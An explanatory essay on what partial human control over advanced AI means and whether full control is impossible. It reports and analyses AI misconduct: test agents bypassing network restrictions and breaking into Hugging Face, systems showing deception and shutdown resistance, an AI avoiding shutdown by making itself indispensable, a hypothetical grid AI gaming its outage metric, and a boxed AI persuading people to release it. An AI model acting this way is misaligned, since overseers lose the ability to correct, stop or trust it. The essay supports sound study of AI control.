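# Partial human control over advanced AI: what it would consist of and when it would be enough

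## What does it mean to control advanced AI only in part?

Control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is people's ability to direct, limit, correct and stop it. People can do all of this with simple programs. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example of a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, which won't surprise engineers once they have verified its source code. By contrast, companies train today's advanced systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand. They also increasingly let these systems work as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps on their own, using other software and the internet.

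Between May and July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that no person directed the individual steps. People stopped the agents, but a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly warned afterwards that this success offered no assurance about more capable systems.

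Partial control of an AI system covers only some matters, works only with some probability, or lasts only for a time. Full control would hold in every matter and every circumstance. Many researchers doubt that people could ever have full control of a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Yampolskiy is one of them, and he also thinks that partial control is probably insufficient in most cases. That claim is hard to judge without knowing what people would control, and writers on AI use the word "control" for several different things.

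### Systems and outcomes

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes influence over things from the ability to get what one wants. In its example, a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry even after a good harvest. The second kind of control, control of outcomes, is people's ability to set attainable goals for their lives and societies and reliably achieve them, whether or not they direct every AI system.

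Most writing about "loss of control" focuses on the AI systems themselves. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define it from the developer's standpoint, as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. Chin and colleagues think this misses a good deal. A court flooded with AI-generated fake evidence becomes less able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI has escaped anyone's command or gained power for itself.

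People can control an outcome without controlling each action that leads to it. A delivery company sets routes, rules and bonuses, and its parcels arrive on time even though the drivers decide how to drive and unload. Chin and colleagues hold that humanity might likewise keep control of what it cares about without directing every AI. Some researchers fear the opposite for whole societies, in which people can still switch off any given machine but have little influence left over their economy or politics.

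### Control and oversight

Oversight means watching and reviewing what an AI system does, with or without the power to change anything. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, found that laws and standards often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, and proposed distinguishing them mainly by timing. Control acts before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or in policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them, or give someone a reason to avoid future ones.

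In Manheim and Homewood's examples, a car's fuel injection works too fast for any person to supervise, so engineers control it by fixing its limits in advance. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it is exercising oversight and providing a remedy. Liability for damage and the right to appeal an automated decision also belong to oversight. They class an alarm that alerts staff to unusual behaviour as preventive oversight, but it prevents nothing unless the person who hears it can step in. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore also needs control.

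Requiring a person's approval, known as having a "human in the loop", does not guarantee human control. Some organisations include the person only as a formality, in a system that is not designed to let them use their judgment. In other cases the person has the authority to decide but does not understand what they are approving. For example, watching a language model rewrite part of a large program achieves little, because even the program's developers often cannot tell what such a change will affect.

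The line between oversight and control is not always sharp. Suppose machines in a factory make a product and an inspector rejects defective items. One manager may describe this as an automated line with human oversight, and another as a single system that includes human control. Manheim and Homewood accept that the choice is partly the manager's, but they ask the organisation to state which method it relies on, against which risk, and how the method could fail. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control more strictly. They require someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while this can still change the result, so an ability to warn, audit, publish or recommend is not enough.

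### What an AI can do and what it wants

Yampolskiy reports that control methods are commonly divided into two families. Capability control limits the harm a system can do. Developers may run the system in a sealed environment, fit a shut-off mechanism, or set tripwires that halt it if it does something forbidden. Motivational control shapes the system's goals so that it would avoid harm even without those restraints. Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand here. Chin and colleagues ascribe goals to both companies and AI systems based on how they behave, without making any claim about consciousness.

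People can limit an AI system's capability by restricting its affordances, which are what its surroundings make possible, or its permissions, which are what people have authorised it to do. An agent that has an internet connection but has been told not to use it has the affordance without the permission. If it ignored that instruction, only a change to its surroundings, such as cutting the connection, would keep it offline.

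According to Yampolskiy, researchers generally agree that capability control is at best a temporary measure for a superintelligence, and developers would probably have to build in motivational control at the design stage. Success at this is usually called alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals match what people intend or value. Uuk and colleagues argue that alignment with the developer's intentions is sufficient for control but not necessary, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable and strong enough safeguards might keep an unaligned one under control.

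Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with AI risk. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would exceed people so far in speed, complexity and depth of thought that their control over it would be impossible or meaningless. Whether alignment gives people control depends on what control requires. If it requires only that the system does what its developers intend, alignment is enough. If people must also be able to follow what the system is doing and stop it on their own judgment, even a benevolent system can be outside their control.

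Corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without interfering, is a motivation especially relevant to partial control. Although it is a trait of the system itself, it is valuable because it keeps external restraints usable. If people are wrong about a corrigible system's other goals, they still have a chance to correct those goals.

### Four ways of obeying an order

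How much a person decides also depends on how the system interprets instructions. Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car would respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | The passenger decides what happens, and the AI takes the words almost literally |
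| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road | The passenger decides that the car stops; the AI decides where and when |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop | The passenger supplies the purpose, as the AI understands it; the AI decides how to serve it |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because a workout would do the passenger good | The AI decides |

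Explicit control leaves the most to the human, which is dangerous because the car will stop in fast traffic if told to stop. It also fails on paradoxical orders, because no system can fully comply with "Disobey me." With each step down the table, the AI has more room to avoid a foolish or harmful reading of the order, and the passenger has less say in what happens. Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control or hand it to the AI, but that neither choice gives them both control and safety, because people also give contradictory and malicious orders.

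Uuk and colleagues adopt the scheme but rename aligned control "intention-based" control, to avoid confusion with alignment in general. They set aside explicit and delegated control because each has serious problems, and define loss of control as the failure of implicit or intention-based control.

The four types describe how an order turns into an action, but not whether the passenger can reverse that action. Under delegated control, a car might head for the gym unasked but turn round when told to, which leaves its passenger a good deal of control, or it might lock its doors, which leaves none. People often delegate decisions they can take back, for instance to accountants and travel agents. Yampolskiy's claim that handing decisions to an AI effectively removes all control from humans therefore follows only if they cannot reclaim those decisions. Perhaps they could not reclaim them from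 a superintelligence, but that needs a separate argument, because the definition of delegated control does not imply it.

### Five abilities for meaningful control

Aguirre's account of control pays more attention to taking decisions back. "Meaningful human control" of an AI system, as he uses the phrase, requires five properties, which in plain terms amount to five things that people can do:

- comprehend the system, that is, understand what it is doing and why;
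- modify its goals;
- set boundaries on its behaviour;
- override its decisions;
- shut it down in an emergency.

This is a broader notion of control than the one in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an earlier survey of research on existential safety. *ARCHES* treats comprehension and instruction as separate human capabilities, and keeps the word "control" for the ability to retain or regain hold of a situation when people cannot understand or instruct the system in the normal way. Pulling the plug is the clearest case, because it can override every other instruction. Someone who can reliably unplug a machine but has no idea what it is doing has control of it in the *ARCHES* sense, but has just one of Aguirre's five abilities.

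The wider list is more useful for describing partial control, because a user can have some of these abilities without the others, and in existing products this happens. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and their AI agents, examines whether a user can bound what an agent will do, stop it while it acts, and reverse the action afterwards. In the incidents it covers, users could easily hand over authority but had almost no way to limit it. The limits that companies did impose were usually blunt. For example, the design-software firm Figma disabled a whole feature, and Microsoft capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot. Users who regained control mostly did so by a different route from the one they used to give orders, such as a second device, an administrator or, in one case, police entering an apartment.

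Reversal should be added to Aguirre's five elements of control. It means undoing what a decision has done, whereas an override stops the decision before it takes effect. Reversal is possible only if someone designed the operation to preserve what reversal requires. For example, a deleted file can be restored if the system kept a copy. When the earlier state can't be restored, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, people have control only if they can prevent or constrain the decision before its effects become irreversible.

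### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues instead define control by outcomes, as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, people don't control whether they travel faster than light, because physics forbids it. They also don't control whether they win the lottery, because they can't win it reliably, or whether the sun rises, because it rises whatever they do. Achieving a goal reliably doesn't require certainty. Engineers may count it as success if a piece of equipment stays within its operating conditions 95% of the time.

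Formally, the entity is whoever sets the goal (a person, a company or a country), and the system is the means of pursuing it. For a goal g and a system s, the function f(g, s) is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of reaching it, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control of g if some system s is available to it for which f(g, s) = yes. Because the system only needs a high chance of success, an entity may be in control and still fail. It may also be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is part of the other. For example, the delivery company controls whether its parcels arrive in time but not how its drivers take corners.

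Chin and colleagues then list four things that an entity needs. It must be able to set goals, and to reset them when circumstances change or a goal turns out to be unreachable. It also needs a working control loop, in which it senses its surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses what has changed. Finally, it needs what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough different responses to meet the disturbances that the environment produces. A thermostat has a control loop, but it lacks requisite variety and will fail in a blizzard if its heater is weak or if it takes the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues add that only the variety a system will actually use counts, so a powerful heater set never to run at full power may fail in the same blizzard.

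The last requirement is alignment of subsystems, which means that the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole, at least where they meet. The delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, but it does not need them to like its expansion plans. This requirement is in tension with the need for variety, because rules that keep the parts aligned also limit what they can do when something unexpected happens. If an organisation forbids an AI system from taking any action the organisation has not foreseen, the system becomes more predictable but less useful in an emergency.

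None of the four requirements is ever met completely. Goals can fail for reasons nobody foresaw, loops break down, no system can respond to every disturbance, and anyone who works through other people or agents gives up some power. Chin and colleagues conclude that nobody ever has absolute control of anything. By that standard, control of AI can only be partial, and this alone is no reason for alarm. Concern about advanced AI should focus on how much control is missing and which part.

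One weakness of the definition is that Chin and colleagues let those who set the goals judge what is plausible and what is reliable. A population that had slowly learned to want only what its machines would deliver anyway could then meet the definition. Chin and colleagues can answer that losing the ability to set goals in some domain is a partial loss of control under their definition. But an outsider would find that loss hard to detect, because contented people and people who have lowered their ambitions give much the same answers when asked.

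### A power grid run by AI

Suppose a city has an AI system run its electricity grid. The system forecasts demand, tells power stations and batteries how much to supply, and switches lines on and off thousands of times a day. The city council sets the system's aims, which are to keep outages few, put hospitals first, and keep bills below a ceiling. A few engineers watch from a control room.

The engineers only partly understand the AI. They can read every voltage and switching order, but they cannot reconstruct why it chose one switching pattern over the others available. They can change its goals more easily. When the council votes to put lower emissions ahead of lower bills, an engineer enters the new priority and the mix of supply shifts within the hour. Hard limits cover only some of the AI's actions. Protective relays disconnect any overloaded line, whatever the AI has ordered, but nothing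 similar limits the price signals it sends to household car chargers, because the people who set the limits did not think of those signals as dangerous.

The engineers can override a decision only if they have time to act before it takes effect. They can cancel a maintenance outage that the AI has planned for tomorrow, but a switching order that takes effect in a fiftieth of a second is carried out before anyone can read it. As with the fuel injection, they can control such orders only by setting limits in advance.

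Suppose a city can disconnect its AI within seconds using an emergency switch, but it dismissed its human dispatchers years ago, and whole districts would lose power without the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, describes how an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) makes a similar point mathematically. It defines an agent as "shutdown instructable" if it keeps people in a position to notice when shutdown is needed and obeys when they ask for it. Such an agent can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because even a fully alert person might not give the order if turning it off would do enough damage.

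On most days, the city does better against the four requirements of Chin and colleagues. The council can set and reset goals, although it depends on the AI's own forecasts to learn which goals are attainable. The AI's control loop of meter readings, decisions and switching repeats many times a minute. The council supervises the AI through a second loop that relies on a quarterly report, so a fault in how the AI treats one district could persist for months before anyone with authority heard of it.

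The available responses have enough variety to handle a heatwave, but not an ice storm and a cyberattack on the same night. A rule that keeps a third of the battery capacity in reserve reduces that variety further. Alignment fails in one case. The AI's target is to minimise the outage minutes that smart meters record, and the older districts have few smart meters. When supply runs short, the easiest way for the AI to score well is to cut power to those districts first, which no one on the council wanted.

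On an ordinary day, the lights are on and the bills are below the ceiling, so the city has control over the goals it cares about, even though its engineers do not fully understand the system and cannot override most of what it does. On the night of the storm, the engineers can still shut the system down, which is one of Aguirre's five abilities, but doing so would not bring the power back.

### The ways in which control can be partial

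Control of the grid is partial in scope because it covers the load on each line but not the price signals. How much such a gap matters depends on its level. Chin and colleagues note that an entity can lose control of a minor goal and still control the larger one above it. They cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which keeping control of a high-level aim can require giving up control at lower levels. A city that insisted on approving every switching order, for example, would have frequent blackouts. A gap is dangerous when higher goals depend on what is left uncontrolled. The price signals could be such a gap if they led every car in the city to start charging at the same moment.

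Control can also be partial in the sense that it works only with some probability. For a heater, engineers can count the failures and calculate a rate. With a capable AI system, that rate may change, because the failures need not be random. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the UN panel warned that present safeguards could fail against systems able to work out how the safeguards operate and find ways past them. If a barrier stopped 99 of 100 attempts in testing, we can infer little about how well it will stop a system that has learned which attempt got through. Yampolskiy denies that safety can be partial where the possible harm is existential. Whether that follows depends on how large the remaining risk is and what people would have to give up to reduce it further.

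Control can also be partial because it is temporary. It may be adequate this year and later lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The environment may produce disturbances that nobody planned for, a subsystem's goals may drift, or people may lose the skills they would need to take over, as the city did when it let its dispatchers go. If researchers are right that capability control of a superintelligence would be temporary, it would be partial in this sense even if it worked perfectly at first. Temporary control can still be worth having if people use the time to prepare something better. But people may mistake it for lasting control, because the two look the same on any given day.

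Finally, control always belongs to particular people or groups. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a paper on interface design, would give each group its own controls. Ordinary users could start and stop a system, experts could adjust its settings and rules, and regulators could read its logs and audit its past decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues see a similar division in the development of the most advanced AI, but are less satisfied with it. Companies build the systems and decide what to do with them. Independent evaluators can examine the systems and give warnings but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which exists when someone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which exists when identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and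 time to decide that this should be done. In September 2026 Microsoft's AI division published a draft rule that its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for the models, but observe that it leaves open who is able to correct or shut them down and who decides to do so.

In the city, the company that supplies the grid's AI can retrain it overnight. The engineers can switch it off, but may need the mayor's permission. A regulator reads the logs a month later. People in the older districts, who lose power when supply runs short, can do none of these things. For them, the grid is out of control on evenings when the council believes it is working well.

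## Is full control of advanced AI impossible?

The city could improve its control over the power grid by limiting the price signals and hiring dispatchers again. But several researchers argue that no series of improvements would give people full control over sufficiently advanced AI. Some offer mathematical proofs, while others reason from what intelligence is, how companies compete, or what machines are made of.

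People use "impossible" in two senses in this debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, distinguishes a proof that something cannot be done, given certain axioms, from the admission "I can't see any way to do that." A proof would have to cover every design anyone might think of, so a single working counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy wants a proof, but most of the other arguments are of the second, weaker kind. Some of these weaker arguments matter more for partial control.

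### A perfect test for harm

The best-known proof comes from computability theory, which studies what questions a computer program can answer. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) shows that nobody can write a program that inspects any other program before it runs and always reports correctly whether that program will harm people. Such a checker would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

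The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for every program and input. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

The proof about harm goes like this:

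1. Suppose there is a function Harm(R, D) that always finishes, and returns TRUE if program R run on input D harms people and FALSE if it does not.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world so that this step is harmless. If T ever stops, HaltHarm then runs a routine that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
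4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm with the input (T, I). The answer TRUE means that T stops, and FALSE means that it never does.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So no such function Harm exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a strategy that blocks a program if the program would harm people and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs Harm to decide whether to block a program, so it is impossible too. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can, and that its input is as complicated as the state of the world.

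Alfonseca and colleagues also draw on Rice's theorem, a more general result from 1953. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. This holds even for modest questions, such as whether a program accepts exactly one password. It also holds for whether a program is superintelligent, so they warn that we might not even know when a superintelligence has arrived.

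### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe through formal verification, the mathematical checking of software against a specification. In the journal version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This may be right, but it is a prediction about which designs would be useful, which is a question outside computability theory.

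A better reason to doubt that verifying a single program would be enough is that the program may be able to run any other program it receives, as an ordinary laptop can. Checking it for every possible input is then as hard as checking all programs, and the halting problem returns. But engineers can limit what a system can do to the world without predicting what it will calculate. The owner of a laptop with no network connection knows that it will not send an email, whatever it calculates. The protective relays on the city's grid work on the same principle.

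The limits must still cover every harmful output, and it is hard to tell whether some outputs are harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues cite experiments by Yudkowsky which suggest that even an AI that only answers questions might persuade people to release it. Yampolskiy once proposed allowing such an AI only yes-or-no answers. An AI in a box that lets no signal through would be harmless, but it would also be useless.

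Alfonseca and colleagues require a safety check to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Their theorem does not rule out a check that drops the second requirement and approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety. Such a check would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one as long as its definition of harm was right. The hard parts would be writing that definition and then finding any capable AI that passes.

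Real computers also have finite memory, unlike the machines in Turing's proof. In principle, someone could decide whether a program on a finite machine will stop by running it until it either stops or repeats an earlier state. This is impractical because the number of possible states doubles with every bit of memory. The practical obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, which differs greatly from one program to another.

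Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the amount of work with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The record-holder with five states writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and the best known with six states writes more than 10 to the power of 18,267 symbols. No general method can identify busy beavers, and they think it reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligence would be harder still. But they explain that it can be possible to identify the busy beavers for any given number of states, although the methods needed become more complex without limit as that number grows. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that the five-state record is the true maximum.

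The journal version is more careful than the preprint in other ways. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues argued that containment was impossible in principle, but in 2021 they limited the claim to "total containment". They also added that people would, at best, have to accept an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. Billions of smartphone users already accept a similar risk, since nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that launches a missile. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that people would be justified in feeling as confident, in practice, about a superintelligence. One reason to share their doubt is that an error rate is measured over a population of programs, and a program trying to pass the check is not typical of that population.

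### Unpredictable and unverifiable

Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, whose journal version appeared in 2022, draws on many fields, including control theory, economics and physics, to argue that advanced AI can't be fully controlled. In one of his own proofs, he argues that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

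This shows at most that nobody can predict all of its decisions. A beginner who cannot guess a chess program's next move can still predict that the move will be legal and that the program will win. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions could do better than chance, though he expects them to be weakest for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar situations. For many purposes it's enough to know the bounds of a system's behaviour, as with the car's fuel injection. But a superintelligence might still find harmful actions that nobody had thought to rule out.

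Yampolskiy also argues that people cannot fully verify an advanced AI. Even a mathematical proof of safety may contain a mistake. A proof about an AI's actions would not establish their consequences, because nobody has a complete model of the physical world. Engineers would also have to repeat the proof for every new version of the code. The possibility of a mistake rules out only certainty, and people build bridges without it. Having to repeat the proof is a more practical problem. If a company retrains its system overnight, a proof that took a year to write does not cover the new version.

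One reply to both Yampolskiy and Alfonseca is that engineers don't have to control every possible machine. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Yampolskiy quotes, agrees that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligence that arrived from outer space. But people are building these machines, and can choose designs they can control.

Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but expects it to fail in practice. In 2020 he noted that a leading machine-learning conference drew more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop at the same event might draw 100. If about 1% of researchers are concerned with safety, and each is ten times as productive as the others, the safety-minded group would have roughly a 9% chance of building the first general AI. The other 91% of the time, he concludes, people would face an arbitrary AI from among those easiest to make.

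This calculation assumes that a randomly chosen researcher will build the first general AI, although companies build such systems in large teams and can require everyone on them to follow safety rules. The word "arbitrary" also has two senses here. Rice's theorem is about a procedure that must handle every program, but a system built by careless people is one particular program, which may or may not be possible to verify. Carelessness is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't make control mathematically impossible.

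Russell's reply has a weakness too. Developers choose an AI's training data and the behaviour they reward, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine what the system does. They know far more about the system than they would about a visitor from space, but far less than a programmer knows about tic-tac-toe.

Many of Yampolskiy's other results also concern perfection. The cybernetician Ashby showed that a regulator which responds only to error can never be completely successful. A thermostat that held a room at exactly the right temperature would receive no error signal, so it could not keep making the corrections needed to hold it there. Thermostats still keep houses warm despite this limit. Sawsan Haider argues that complete control of AI is unattainable, but defines it as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements, a standard that no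 employer's control over an employee meets either.

A result by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd bears more directly on partial control because it concerns how much control is possible. They showed that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could without that information. How much people can control a system therefore depends in part on how much they can find out about it. If a system becomes more complicated but people learn about it no faster than before, they can expect to control a smaller share of what it does.

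### Controlling something more intelligent

Yampolskiy's central claim is that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. He starts from another theorem of Ashby's, proved with Roger Conant, that the most successful and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy holds that people can't model a superintelligence. They might build a machine to control it, but he thinks this machine would have to be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, so it would need a controller of its own, and so on without end.

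Conant and Ashby's theorem applies to the best possible regulator, but much worse ones are often good enough. A farmer can keep a bull in a field with a fence and no model of the bull's mind. Yampolskiy would answer that a superintelligence, unlike a bull, could work out how the fence was built. The endless chain of controllers also follows only if a controller must always match what it controls. If a slightly weaker overseer can reliably supervise a slightly stronger system, a finite chain of overseers could start with people. Only experiments can show whether that works and how far such a chain can extend.

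Yampolskiy quotes an opposing view from Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. They agree that a much more intelligent system could be nearly impossible to control if it were trying to escape, but reply that its designers decide what it tries to do. Yampolskiy also considers babies, who get far more capable adults to look after them. He says the babies do well out of this but are not in control. He is right, but the example counts against the idea that weaker parties always do badly.

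Yampolskiy also infers impossibility from a lack of evidence. He first writes that there seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely, then concludes that it cannot be done and that no safe design exists. No superintelligence exists yet, so there is little direct evidence either way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom he also quotes, thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible. The word "permanently" also makes the claim harder to refute, because fifty years of control would not be enough. Yampolskiy predicts that every safety mechanism will eventually fail, and he has written elsewhere that one should "just wait longer" if a security system hasn't failed yet.

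Yampolskiy studies what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that a solution for this system would also work for easier ones, and that people will eventually have to face this case as technology advances. But the easier cases may have a solution even if the hardest one does not, and Yampolskiy leaves those for future work.

He also concedes that partial control could be valuable. He expects AI's autonomy to rise and people's control to fall as AI becomes more capable, but he thinks people could stop at a point where they give up some capability in return for some control. A system at that point could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. He suggests looking into collections of powerful but narrow AI services, each of which would be easier to control than a single general system. He also writes that people can make AI safer in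 proportion to their efforts.

Yampolskiy cites another proof that does not depend on intelligence. Even if engineers prove that an advanced AI program is safe, someone who obtains a copy could remove its safety features and distribute the result too widely for anyone to recall, or someone else could independently build an equally capable program without those features. No technical safeguard inside the original program can prevent this, but people can, for instance by guarding the program and limiting access to the computers needed to run it.

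### Conflict, speed and competition

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre makes three arguments, about conflict, speed and competition, that people could not have meaningful control over superintelligence. He counts control as meaningful only if people have all five of the abilities in his definition.

The argument from conflict is that control is adversarial by nature. It pits people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and Aguirre expects people to lose regardless of the constraints they initially place on the AI. He points out that existing AI systems already show deception and resistance to shutdown.

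This argument holds only if the system is an opponent. Everitt and Hutter reply that it need not be one if its designers succeed in giving it the right goals. The argument also assumes that superior ability outweighs any starting advantage, but a chess grandmaster who begins without a queen and both rooks can lose to a decent club player. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers it speculative that AI systems would acquire that much power. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents can settle into arrangements other than conquest or extermination. Even if that is right, peace between people and an AI when neither can defeat the other would at best leave people with some control of outcomes, not control of the AI.

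The argument from speed is meant to hold even if the AI is perfectly aligned and no conflict arises. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose fast-growing company operates 50 times faster than the chief executive does. During eight hours of the chief executive's sleep, the company goes through 400 hours, equal to ten 40-hour working weeks. For the chief executive, a year of the company's business passes in about a week, and a quarterly report arrives every 44 hours.

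Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, finds this argument quite persuasive. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) explains that the chief executive's staff mean well but cannot wait weeks for every answer, so they develop procedures for working around the chief executive and move more and more decisions to people who can make them in time. The chief executive never loses a fight and may still hold every formal power.

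People can control fast systems without approving each action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures, as long as these still let people constrain important behaviour when conditions change. The chief executive could similarly cap the company's debt and have auditors who work at the company's speed stop any borrowing above the cap. This works well for dangers the chief executive foresaw, but controlling the rest depends on the auditors' judgment, and the chief executive is too slow to supervise them closely either.

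The chief executive could also order the company to wait for approval before any major step. That would restore control over those steps, but the company would lose most of its speed. So the argument from speed shows that control would cause long delays, and that people would have to choose which decisions were worth them. It doesn't show that control is impossible, even with a very large difference in speed.

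The problem could arise even without superintelligence. A participant in a discussion at Understanding AI considered systems barely more capable than the best human experts, but 100 times as fast and able to do for a cent what a human expert would do for about $100. If such systems did trillions of years' worth of expert work every year, the participant thought controlling them would probably be difficult and expensive, and might be completely infeasible.

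Aguirre argues that competition might keep people from accepting the sacrifices that control requires. Companies and countries are racing to build advanced AI. Those that delegate more to it can work faster and more cheaply, so a company that makes its AI wait for approval may lose out to one that does not. An AI might also spread copies of itself beyond anyone's reach. These pressures would work against strong safeguards even if engineers knew how to build them.

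Aguirre's argument about competition concerns the industry's current path, not whether control is technically possible. He allows that developers might achieve controlled superintelligence by building formally verified systems with extreme care and making them more capable only gradually. But this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities, and he expects superintelligence to arrive long before the means of controlling it. His conclusion would be weaker if laws or agreements changed the industry's path. It applies to partial control as much as to full control, because a company in a race has a reason to cut back any safeguard that slows it down.

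### The physical needs of machines

The systems theorist Forrest Landry has made an argument that, if sound, applies whatever goals people give to AI. Supporters and critics have debated it at length on online forums under the name "substrate-needs convergence". It concerns AI that no longer needs people and can make and maintain all of its own parts, as well as the mines and factories needed to produce them.

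Such an AI would consist of a huge population of components, which changes as machines replace old parts and learn new behaviour. Components would become more common if their effects on their surroundings helped more of the same kind to exist. They would not have to intend this, just as small dinosaurs did not have to plan to fly for the hair-like growths on their limbs to become feathers. Machines also need different conditions from living things. Manufacturers melt silicon at over 1,400 °C, finished chips run best in the cold, and human bodies can stand neither extreme. Landry argues that the machines would gradually change the planet to the conditions they need and people would die out, which he estimates would take less than 500 years.

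An AI that wanted to protect people could try to detect and correct such changes. Supporters of the argument reply that it could never measure or model all the effects of its own parts on the world, so its corrections would remove the harmful variants it could detect and leave the rest to spread. They accept that every method of control is incomplete, and ask whether the control that is possible will be enough.

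Critics reply that this would depend on the circumstances. Machines could use the rest of the solar system and leave the Earth alone, though supporters answer that some machines would always stay behind. One critic gives the example of cattle in India, which the Hindu majority could eat but has long declined to. A well-designed AI might also notice the evolutionary pressure and act against it. The critic suggests that such an AI could be robust enough that no failures would be expected even over geological time.

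The critics have the stronger arguments. Even if a control system misses some effects, those effects may not be deadly, and people may be able to repair the damage faster than it builds up. Selection also needs variation, and machines can check digital copies against the original bit by bit and reject any that differ. Landry's argument still describes a danger that good intentions would not remove, but people can avoid it by never letting machines run the whole chain of production on their own.

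### The case that AI is easy to control

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose take almost the opposite view. In their essay "AI is easy to control", they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is much more pessimistic.

In their essay, Pope and Belrose compare how people can control AI with how they can control one another. Parents and employers cannot read a person's brain or edit it directly, but developers can inspect every number inside an AI system, choose everything it sees in training, decide exactly what to reward, and run as many experiments on it as they like. Some of the essay's critics agree that these are real advantages.

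The critics dispute how much these advantages help. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* grants that access to an AI's internal numbers is a reason for hope, but notes a huge gap between having those numbers and understanding what goes on inside. Research on closing that gap has been slow, so developers may learn to build dangerous systems before they learn to understand them. Another objection is that an AI might reach new conclusions by thinking, as a person can have an idea about physics while lying in bed. Its developers would then be less able to control what it believes by choosing what it sees.

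Pope and Belrose expect training to remove hidden goals, because it keeps adjusting the whole system towards the behaviour that developers reward. Critics point out that people can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it or having the brain overwrite it. Belrose asks why anyone should expect the brain's reward system to overwrite all such desires, and how we know that it isn't already overwriting some. It remains unclear how much people can tell us about AI systems, whose training works differently.

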